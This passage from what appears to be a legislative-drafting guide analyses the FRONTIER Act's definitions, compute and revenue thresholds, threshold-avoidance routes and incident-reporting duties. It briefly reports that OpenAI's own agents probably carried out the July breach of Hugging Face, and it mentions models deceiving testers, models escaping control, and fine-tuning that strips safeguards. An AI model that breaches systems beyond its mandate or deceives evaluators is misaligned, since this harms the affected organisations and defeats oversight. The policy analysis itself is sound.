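The bill's other key definitions depend on the term "artificial intelligence model". A foundation model is a kind of artificial intelligence model, a frontier model is a kind of foundation model, and a company becomes a frontier developer by training one. When a statute leaves a term undefined, courts use its ordinary meaning, and nobody would doubt that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an AI model. Products built from several models are less clear. Suppose a company sells an assistant that passes each request to one of three models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. The company has three models below the bill's threshold if a model is a set of parameters, but it may have one model above the threshold,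 trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, if a model is a system. A developer could choose this design to stay below the threshold.

The missing definition also affects companies that do not develop frontier models. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties concerning transparency, audits or incident reports on anyone who builds, trains or owns an "artificial intelligence model". The wording on transparency and audits mentions catastrophic risk, but the wording on incident reports extends to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size. Read literally, that clause would prevent a state from passing an AI law that requires the maker of a small medical model to report the failure of a safety feature, even though the federal duty to report applies only to frontier developers. The clause's heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", suggests a narrower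 purpose, as does the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which describes the section as aimed at state frontier-safety laws such as SB 53.

The one definition that section 9401 does provide also has weaknesses. It covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have set. Adams and colleagues object that it leaves out the word "generate". A language model still fits the definition because it writes by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment, but a lawyer should not have to argue this to show that a law on AI covers a chatbot.

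The June draft instead used four of the five parts of a definition that Congress wrote for the Defense Department in 2018. One of those parts covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could include basic statistical models. Adams and colleagues explain that this breadth helped the department coordinate programs and justify budgets. It caused problems when drafters borrowed the definition for regulation, which needs clearer limits. The June draft's compute threshold would have kept basic statistical models out of the frontier duties, but it would not have narrowed any provision that used the term "artificial intelligence" alone.

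### Running systems through the words

The FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. Someone must also have made it available or used it "in interstate or foreign commerce". Applying this definition to six systems shows where it works and where it doesn't.

| System | Should the law cover it? | Result under the July text |
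|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Covered, if its training used more than 10^26 operations |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | No | Not covered, because its data and output are narrow |
| A much larger version of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA | The sponsors have to decide | Probably not covered, because its data set is not broad |
| A general-purpose model that its developer uses only in-house | Yes, since the bill regulates internal use | Unclear |
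| A start-up's fine-tuned copy of another company's frontier model | The sponsors have to decide | Unclear |
| A general-purpose model released to the public as a "research preview" | Yes | Covered, but its developer may be able to postpone the report |

The sponsors must decide whether the bill should cover the DNA model. A definition based on generality excludes it, however much compute its developer uses, even though it could become more useful than a chatbot for designing a dangerous virus. Adding specialised biological models to the definition would cover it, but would also bring in academic groups that the sponsors may not want to regulate.

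The definition may not cover an in-house model because of its words about commerce, which were not in the June draft. The sponsors probably added them to show that Congress was using its constitutional power over commerce. But courts often read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", so a developer could argue that a model it has trained but not yet released is not a foundation model, and that it need not report the theft of the model's weights. The rest of the bill suggests that in-house models are covered, because it requires large developers to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use and lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend that use in an emergency.

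Fine-tuning raises a harder problem, because it is unclear who "the developer" is. The July text counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to "a preceding foundation model". If "the developer" can be anyone who fine-tunes, a start-up that spends a few hundred dollars adapting a downloadable frontier model would count as having trained a frontier model, and would have to publish a report on it and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. If "the developer" means only the company that did the original training, the start-up has no duties, even if it has removed the safeguards. The June wording fitted the second reading better, because it counted changes that "the developer of such model" made to "such model". The sponsors need to choose, and the adviser can tell them how many companies fine-tune such models and how easily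 fine-tuning removes safeguards.

It is also unclear when a company becomes a frontier developer. A company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model is a frontier developer, but a model becomes a frontier model only once it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company one week into a run planned for twice that amount could claim that it has not yet begun to train a frontier model.

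Calling a product a research preview could be an easy way to avoid the duty to publish a report. That duty begins when a developer deploys a model, and "deploy" excludes sharing a model with others for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview when it opened the service to the public in November 2022. A company could use the same label for a product with millions of users and argue that it was still collecting feedback. Limiting the exclusion to testers working under a contract would make that argument much harder.

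### Terms with two meanings

Replacing each defined term with its definition exposes another problem in the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines "assessment" as a review of a very large developer by an independent verification organization, but it also uses the word in its everyday sense. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, that calls for "an assessment of catastrophic risk". Every frontier developer must publish a report when it makes one. If "assessment" has its defined meaning here, smaller developers can never make a substantial modification, because no verification organization reviews them. A court would probably avoid this result by looking at the context. The June draft defined the longer phrase "audit and assessment", so the clash seems to have arisen when somebody shortened it.

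The bill's definition of "substantial modification" does not work in the compute total for a frontier model, which includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and any "other substantial modification". The definition covers releasing a model's weights, which takes no training compute. It is also circular, because the bill uses the term to decide whether a model is a frontier model, but only a frontier model can have a substantial modification. A developer near the compute threshold could argue that another kind of further training, such as merging two models and training the result, does not count towards the total.

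### Who owns the developer

The FRONTIER Act's tests for large and very large developers add up the revenue and spending of a developer "together with its affiliates". The Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is controlled by it or under common control with it through "such intermediary". This definition seems to leave out direct ownership. A technology company might directly own a lab that spends billions of dollars on AI and earns almost nothing. On this wording, the parent is not an affiliate and its revenue does not count, though it would count if the parent put a holding company between itself and the lab. Because the tests require both high revenue and high spending, the lab would be in neither of the upper tiers and would owe no safety framework or yearly audit.

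The sponsors can hardly have intended this. But a court might be slower to correct it than a wrong letter, because the sentence is grammatical and has a clear meaning. It would also be easy to exploit, since a company could rearrange its ownership without changing the model. SB 53, in Counsel Stack's copy, covers anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person. Federal securities rules extend to control "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". Somebody shortening such a formula could easily have cut the wrong half. The June draft has the same wording, even after a period of public comment and a redraft.

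An adviser who reports all these flaws at once should sort them, so that staff do not spend a meeting on misnumbered paragraphs.

| Flaw | What it affects | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Affiliate" omits direct control | Who is covered | Add "directly, or indirectly" before the words about intermediaries |
| Fine-tuned copies | Who is covered | State whether someone who fine-tunes another company's model is a frontier developer |
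| "Artificial intelligence model" has no definition | Who is covered in unusual cases, and which state laws survive | Restore the June definition, and limit the clause on incident reports to frontier models |
| "In interstate or foreign commerce" | Possibly whether unreleased models are covered | Write "in or affecting" |
| "Initiated the training of" | When coverage begins | Add models that a developer intends to train past the threshold |
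| "Assessment" and "substantial modification" | Possibly who must report changes, and which training counts | Rename the defined terms |
| Penalty list cites (k) | Fines, but not coverage | Replace (k) with (l) and (n) |
| "Sections 5 and 6" | What the Under Secretary must consider | Probably "sections 4 and 5" |
| Letters in place of numbers | Clerical | Cite the numbered paragraphs |
| "10✖26" | Clerical, if it appears in the official print | Print the exponent correctly |

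### Testing a definition of superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence, the subject of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, depends heavily on one definition. Such a definition is hard to test because people disagree about whether any existing system belongs on the inside list. Suppose a draft ban used this wording, invented for the example:

> "Superintelligence" means an artificial intelligence system that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks.

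A chess program clearly falls outside the definition, because it beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. A current general-purpose model is much harder to classify. It can translate between more languages than any one person knows, and it writes short programs faster than a professional. But two honest testers could disagree about whether it exceeds "human performance" at "most" tasks. One might compare it with an average adult and the other with the best specialist in each field. They might also choose different tasks. A list of exam questions would favour the model, while a list that included running a business for a year would favour people.

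Both errors would be serious in a ban. If the definition includes current models, the law prohibits products that millions of people use. If it requires a system to beat the best humans at nearly everything, nobody can show that a system meets it until somebody has built one, which is what the ban is meant to prevent. Even with agreed wording, it would be difficult to measure whether a system meets the definition. METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks alone, and "most cognitive tasks" covers far more. A developer could also avoid the definition by not running the tests, or by selling several specialised systems that together do the work of one general system.

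A workable draft definition would need to name the comparison group, the tasks and who runs the tests. It would also need a sign of ability that a regulator could observe during development. Training compute is the obvious candidate, though it is only a rough guide.

### Defining a technology or defining its use

Some lawyers would avoid these difficulties by leaving AI out of the statute. In the closing chapter of Adams and colleagues' handbook, Nicholas Garcia argues that discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and that a law against the harm will last longer than a law against one tool. His example is US telecommunications law, which Congress wrote with voice calls over dedicated circuits in mind. Regulators then struggled to classify networks that send data in packets. The history of AI definitions offers some support for his argument. The Organisation for Economic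 Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its widely copied definition of an AI system after the release of ChatGPT. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that defines its subject by the decisions a system makes or supports, needed no revision.

But that bill concerned decisions about people, where the harm occurs when the system is used. A frontier developer's duties have to begin earlier, because a thief can steal a model's weights before anyone has used the model, and because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses that its developer cannot list in advance. With a compute threshold, a developer knows before training whether it has duties. A definition based on use also requires further definitions. For example, the drafters of a law on "consequential decisions" have to decide whether that phrase covers a credit limit or a school timetable.

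Garcia accepts that many laws need a definition of AI. The disagreement is mostly about which laws do, and that depends on when a duty has to begin. If it begins when a company rejects a job application, the law can cover the rejection whether a neural network, a spreadsheet or a manager produced it. If it has to begin before release, the law needs a property that the developer can check in advance. The FRONTIER Act uses both methods. It assigns duties by compute and company size, and requires those companies to guard against "catastrophic risk", which it defines largely by its consequences. An adviser can test a clause by deleting the words "artificial intelligence" from it. If the clause still does what the member wants, it probably doesn't need them.

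### Whether more engineers would help

The flaws in the FRONTIER Act only partly support the common complaint that AI definitions fail because no engineer helped write them. An engineer would notice that releasing weights uses no training compute, that three smaller models can work as one product, and that a start-up can fine-tune a frontier model cheaply. But spotting the affiliate problem takes someone who understands corporate ownership, and any patient reader could find the wrong letters, the flaw in the penalty list and the missing definition in section 9401.

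Technical knowledge was sometimes present. Obernolte, the lead sponsor, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. The 2018 defense definition borrows from the theory in a standard AI textbook, but Adams and colleagues still find it vague and far too broad. They trace much of the problem to copying definitions that suited one purpose into laws with another. Garcia adds that AI has no stable boundary, and he calls the difficulty of drawing one "not a drafting failure so much as a signal". An engineer can't remove that difficulty, but can give the drafters a list of real systems to test each version of the definition against.

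## Checking numerical thresholds

A threshold lets a law use a number that officials can check in place of a quality they can't see. The sponsors of a frontier AI bill want to cover models that could help someone build a weapon or that could escape human control. Nobody can observe that danger before training starts, so they use training compute, on the theory that more computation tends to produce a more capable model. A sponsor who proposes a revenue or spending threshold of $500 million may want to cover companies that can afford an audit, or companies whose products have many users, and those two aims could call for different numbers.

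An adviser can begin by asking staff what the number stands in for that they cannot observe directly. The answer helps identify which errors matter. If compute stands in for dangerous ability, leaving a dangerous model below the threshold is a serious gap. If revenue stands in for the ability to pay, the worse error is placing a small firm above the threshold. The adviser can then check how a developer would measure the number, which companies fall on each side today, how they could stay below the threshold, how soon it will become outdated, and who may change it.

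### Estimating training compute

Written as a formula, the usual estimate for a standard language model is:

> FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to tell 10^25 operations from 10^26. Meta reports that its open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for this model, which matches Meta's own figure.

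It is less reliable close to a legal line. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens:

> 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

A developer's first training run might use 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4 percent below the 10^26 threshold in recent US bills. The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which takes another 4.8 × 10^24 operations, or 5 percent of the first run. This brings the total to 1.008 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts reinforcement learning, so a company that counted only the first run would wrongly conclude that it had no duties.

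The 5 percent figure is open to argument. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many practice answers, and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the parameters. Writing the answers takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 4.8 × 10^24 operations are enough to generate six trillion tokens. A developer that counted only the adjustments, and treated the writing as ordinary use of the model, might bring its total back under the threshold. A recital in the EU AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but the FRONTIER Act's list does not mention synthetic data.

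Staff can make a much larger mistake with the number of parameters. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has two trillion parameters but uses 100 billion at a time, training it on 4 × 10^13 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Someone who put the full two trillion into the formula would get 4.8 × 10^26, which is twenty times too high and would wrongly place the model above the US threshold.

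An adviser can cross-check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 28,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, perform about 9.7 × 10^25 operations. At 42 percent, they perform about 1.02 × 10^26. An outsider can't tell which share is right without the developer's logs.

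A bill that sets a compute threshold therefore needs to include a method for counting operations or give an agency the power to write one. Section 3 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce several rulemaking powers, but none covers the counting method. The government also would not necessarily know who had done the counting. Only large developers must register, so a smaller developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

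### The numbers in current laws and bills

Lawmakers have mostly settled on training-compute thresholds of 10^26 operations in the United States and 10^25 in the EU, but they combine these with very different monetary thresholds. One recent House bill, H.R. 9917, has no compute figure and instead measures training by what the computing would cost at US cloud prices. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a powerful AI system slowed down or shut down.

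| Text | Compute line (operations) | Money line |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a model already over the line | Computing worth over $100 million, or over $10 million for the fine-tuning |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
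| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | None |
| European Commission guidelines on the Act, 2025 | Over 10^23 suggests a general-purpose model; over one-third of the original compute makes a modifier a provider | None |
| June 2026 discussion draft | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year for any duty, over $500 million for the upper tier |
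| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10^26 | None for the lowest tier; revenue and spending over 36 months for the two upper tiers |
| H.R. 9917 | None | Computing worth over $100 million, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which the state passed shortly before the June federal draft appeared, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related. Their thresholds may still differ, so an adviser should copy the numbers from the enacted text.

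The FRONTIER Act's numbers may also change. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on November 19, 2026, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased. According to the summary, the updated bill would not override state laws that are more protective. Comparing federal and state thresholds therefore matters more, because a company below a federal tier could still be above a state's.

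The FRONTIER Act is unclear about start-ups that fine-tune someone else's frontier model, and the EU guidelines could help settle the question. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that means more than 3.3 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, so the rule would exempt nearly every such start-up. It would also exempt one that used little compute to remove a model's safeguards, which the sponsors may not want.

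To check which models the thresholds cover today, an adviser would ideally have a list of models with their training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates such figures, had found more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, but far fewer above 10^26. It estimated about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. These estimates are now more than a year old. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, and there seem to be no published outside estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. An adviser can say that a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol is probably above the US threshold, but should not give staff a figure for it.

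### Testing the company-size tiers

Between June and July 2026, the sponsors of the federal bill replaced a test of annual revenue with a test of revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer is one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that period. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Averaged over the three years, the revenue thresholds are only about $17 million and $1.7 billion a year.

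Five invented companies show what changed. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has no affiliates.

| Company | Revenue last calendar year | Revenue, 36 months | AI development spending, 36 months | Tier in June draft | Tier in FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a lab with almost nothing on sale | $20 million | $30 million | $3 billion | None | Lowest |
| Birch, a lab with a new product | $200 million | $300 million | $4 billion | Lower | Large |
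| Cedar, an established software firm | $2 billion | $6 billion | $600 million | Upper | Lowest |
| Dogwood, a fast-growing lab | $4 billion | $4.8 billion | $40 billion | Upper | Large |
| Elm, a leading lab | $12 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | Upper | Very large |

The clearest gain from the new test is that it covers Birch, which spends heavily on frontier models but has little revenue so far. The old $500 million revenue threshold would have excluded Birch, and SB 53's threshold still does. Under the July text, Birch must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.

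Cedar moves the other way, because it has ample revenue to pay for an audit but spends too little on AI to qualify as large. The sponsors may have wanted this result, since a company that spends $600 million over three years is probably not leading the field. But the computing to train a model with 10^26 operations may cost little more than $100 million, so Cedar could have trained several.

Alder's exemption is harder to defend. It has spent $3 billion on frontier models but owes no safety framework because it has hardly sold anything. A lab that kept its models for its own research could stay exempt indefinitely. Such a company is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. Removing the revenue condition from the large tier would bring in Alder and leave Cedar out. Changing the "and" between the two conditions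 to "or" would bring in both, but it would also cover any frontier developer that had earned $50 million in three years, however little it spent.

The July text repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. If Dogwood is at $4.8 billion on March 1 and now earns $400 million a month, it will be over $5 billion on April 1 as long as the month that drops out of the window brought in less than $200 million. Under a test based on the previous calendar year, the change would not have counted until January.

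The prior-year test in H.R. 9917 causes a worse delay. A system must have earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so one released in March cannot qualify until the next year. If each new version counts as a separate system, a company that replaces its best model every few months might never have one that qualifies. The bill also covers only systems that an operator offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

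Spending is also harder to measure than revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, and it counts a purchase in full even if the company spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. It does not list the cost of serving customers. A company's only large AI expense might be a $16 billion data centre, used partly for training and partly to answer customers' questions. If the company assigns 60 percent of the cost to training, it has spent $9.6 billion and does not count as very large. At 65 percent, it has spent $10.4 billion and meets the spending test. The company chooses the split itself, so an adviser could suggest requiring it to use the same split in every filing, or counting shared equipment in full.

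### Staying below the line

Stopping a training run early is the simplest way to avoid a compute threshold, but how much training the developer gives up depends on the size of the planned run. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a company planning 1.01 × 10^26 could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and give up only about 2% of its training. A company planning 5 × 10^26 would have to give up about four-fifths. Early stopping is therefore mainly a problem with models near the threshold, and the legal status of their developers is also where relying on a disputed estimate would do the most harm.

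Other methods let a developer keep more of the ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in earlier work: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation for inference (running the model after training). An adviser can test a bill's wording against each.

Expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and training it further. Suppose the first run took 7 × 10^25 operations and the later training takes 4 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act seems to require the developer to add the two, since it counts later work on "a preceding foundation model". But if one company did the first run and another did the second, the answer again depends on who counts as "the developer". The same difficulty arises when a developer assembles a new model from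 parts of several old ones.

Developers can also reuse a model through distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". A student with 30 billion parameters that trains on ten trillion tokens uses 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the US threshold, though it may pick up much of the teacher's skill. The FRONTIER Act does not add the teacher's compute to the student's. A company that trained both would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it would not have to publish a report on the student or cover the student in its safety framework. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

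Extra inference is the hardest of the four for a training threshold to capture. A user can have a model attempt a problem 100 times and keep the best answer, or let it reason at length before it replies. The model may then solve problems it would otherwise fail, with no change to its training compute. *Beyond Training* compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. The most detailed defence of the EU threshold that it discusses covers only training and treats how to enforce rules on inference as an open problem.

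An adviser should be cautious about suggesting a second threshold for inference compute. The customer often decides how much compute to use, and the amount varies from one question to the next, so a developer could not work out its duties in advance. Requiring safety tests to give the model as much inference compute as a determined user could afford would be more practical, though it would help only with models the law already covers.

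### How a threshold ages

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a result that takes *C* operations today will take this many after *t* years:

> C ÷ r^t

Applied to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now, the formula gives:

| Time from now | Efficiency improves 3x a year | Efficiency improves 6x a year |
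|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the slower rate, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using about a ninth of the compute, which is close to the EU's threshold. At the faster rate, it would need less than 3 percent of the compute. A law that takes two years to pass may therefore already fail to cover models as capable as the ones its sponsors had in mind.

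The rate is uncertain. Researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3, so the sixfold column is a pessimistic case. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and their ability to plan a cyberattack may not improve at the same pace. An adviser should give staff a range and explain what the estimate measures.

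The threshold can also come to cover too many companies. Leading developers use the same improvements, along with more and better chips, to train much stronger models, and other companies start to pass 10^26 as well. A threshold that covered only a few laboratories in 2025 could, a few years later, cover dozens of companies whose models are well behind the best. Whether it should then rise or fall depends on the risk it is meant to capture, and a single number can't track two risks that call for opposite changes. A sponsor worried about models that can help build a biological weapon should want the threshold to fall, since that ability becomes available with less compute. A sponsor worried about unknown abilities, which are most likely to appear first in the strongest models, has a reason to let it rise as those models use more compute.

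Dollar thresholds also become outdated. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If it rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million; at $1 an hour, they cost about $69 million. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a fall in cloud prices could have removed a model trained with just over 10^26 operations from the law's scope with no change in its capabilities. H.R. 9917 has the same weakness. Its $100 million threshold corresponds to 7.2 × 10^25 operations at $2 an hour and twice that at $1. Inflation has the opposite effect but acts much more slowly, so a cost threshold adjusted only for inflation will still weaken.

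### Who may change the number

The FRONTIER Act deals with outdated thresholds by letting the Under Secretary raise them but not lower them. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and must review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the reasons. A change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and does not affect earlier obligations.

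This power to increase the thresholds does not match the instructions that come with it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it will best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms mean that dangerous abilities need less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If government testers found in 2028 that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations gave real help in making a chemical weapon, the Under Secretary would be under an instruction to cover models like it but would have no power to do so. A lawyer might argue that the instruction implies a power to lower the threshold. A developer would answer that Congress wrote "increase", and a court would probably agree with the developer.

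Even an increase may be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and later wanted to return to 10^26, that would mean repealing a regulation. Agencies can normally do this, but a developer could object that the repeal was really a decrease. The bill should say whether an increase can be reversed this way.

There are good reasons to let an agency raise a threshold but not lower it. Lowering it puts new duties on companies that Congress did not choose to regulate, and members may want to vote on that themselves. Companies can also plan with more confidence if they know that the agency can only release them from duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow", so the limit looks deliberate. But Congress would have to pass another law each time a threshold needed to come down, and that might take longer than the threshold took to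 go out of date.

The EU gives its executive more discretion. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which could follow from developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but the European Parliament and the Council can each block a change, normally within three months. The number also matters less than it does in the American bill, because passing 10^25 creates only a presumption, and the company can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientists, using criteria that include test results and the number of users.

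California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027 while keeping the $100 million cost test in the statute. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. Like the FRONTIER Act, this leaves the decision to elected members, and it also ensures that the department tells them when the number is too high. The FRONTIER Act's review covers only increases, so it provides no such warning.

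A small amendment to the federal bill would replace "increase" with "adjust" and bar the Under Secretary from going below a floor, such as 10^25, without a new law. Members who dislike that could let the Under Secretary only raise the threshold, but require each two-yearly review to state whether it has become too high, with a copy sent to the committees that would have to act. The second version would be easier to pass, but lowering the threshold would take longer because it would need a new law.

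### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some critics think that an update clause cannot make a compute threshold work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker's objection that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concludes that thresholds fixed in law are likely to fail. Distillation and extra inference support her case, because each can produce a capable system without much training compute. So does Epoch AI's 2025 judgement that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Specialised models of proteins or DNA can also raise biological risks at a scale far below 10^26.

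Defenders reply that compute is only a first filter. Regulators can apply it before anyone can test the model, and it excludes almost every university and small business without making them prove that they are harmless. The law can then require the remaining companies to test what their models can do. On this view, a compute threshold can be an inaccurate measure of danger as long as it covers nearly all the models worth testing, without covering so many others that testing becomes a burden.

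That reply is convincing when the threshold decides who must run tests, but much less so under a ban or a licence, when the threshold would by itself decide whether a company could release a model. It also works only if the threshold is low. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is never tested, whereas a harmless model above it only has to go through a round of testing. Anyone who defends the threshold as a first filter should therefore object to one that can only rise.

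Replacing compute with a capability test would create other problems. A test result comes too late for duties that have to begin during training. A company could also lower its score by doing poorly on purpose or choosing a weak set-up, whereas it can't change the amount of compute it has used by choosing a different prompt. METR's trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unstable a number from a single test can be.

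Most of the texts in the table combine a compute threshold with a second test, and whether they join the two with "and" or "or" matters more than which second test they use. SB 53 requires high compute *and* high revenue for its heavier duties. This protects small companies, but it also means that a developer below either threshold avoids those duties. The EU lets the Commission act on high compute *or* on other evidence of dangerous ability. This covers some models that a compute threshold alone would miss, but it gives companies below the threshold less certainty and the regulator more work.

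The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the developer checks each frontier model for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But nobody has to check a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. An adviser could propose that a large developer also check any smaller model that performs about as well on the developer's tests as one of its frontier models. This would cover most distilled models with little extra work, because the developer already has the tests. It would not cover an equally capable model built by a small company. To cover that model, the sponsors would need either a lower threshold or a power like the Commission's to designate a single model.

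## Turning a safety requirement into legal duties

Definitions and thresholds determine which companies a bill covers, and its operative clauses set out what those companies must do. A member of Congress may begin with a sentence like "developers should report dangerous incidents". Nobody could enforce that, because a company could not tell which incidents are dangerous, how soon to report them or who should receive the report.

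### The parts of a duty

An enforceable safety requirement answers eight questions. In the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, most of the answers are in section 4.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Every frontier developer | Unclear for firms that fine-tune someone else's model |
| What triggers the duty? | Reasonable belief that a "critical safety incident" has occurred | One kind of incident, "loss of control", has no definition |
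| What must the developer do? | Submit a report | It may amend the report later, but no clause says that it must |
| By when? | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The two periods start from differently worded events |
| To whom? | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, or law enforcement in 24-hour cases | The Under Secretary may not hear of the most urgent cases |
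| With what evidence? | The date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | No duty to keep logs |
| With what exceptions? | Deception during a test designed to provoke it | None for trivial losses of control |
| With what penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | No specific ban on false incident reports |

The 72 hours begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The July breach of Hugging Face shows why this trigger is sensible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13, but OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the 72 hours had run from the attack, they would have ended before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. However, the wording lets a developer delay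 the deadline by investigating slowly. Adding "or should have learned" would discourage that, but it would also lead to arguments about what a careful company would have noticed.

The bill handles the most urgent incidents less well. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that it owes the Under Secretary no report once it has called the police. The sponsors could fix this by saying that the 24-hour report is in addition to the 72-hour report.

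Omitting a duty to keep logs matters more than omitting a ban on false reports. Another federal statute already makes it a crime to lie to an agency, but investigators can't recreate logs that a company has deleted on its normal schedule.

Reporting deadlines vary widely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June discussion draft and California's SB 53 both allow 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the U.S. House in late June. It would give developers seven days and require updates, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the same name.

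The right deadline depends on what the government wants to do with the report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses, including preventing repeat incidents, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. All of these need a careful account of the cause, which a company is unlikely to have after three days. But an agency that may have to stop an attack needs to know about it immediately. A bill can serve both purposes by requiring a short notice within 72 hours and a full report a month later.

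### Instructing legislative counsel

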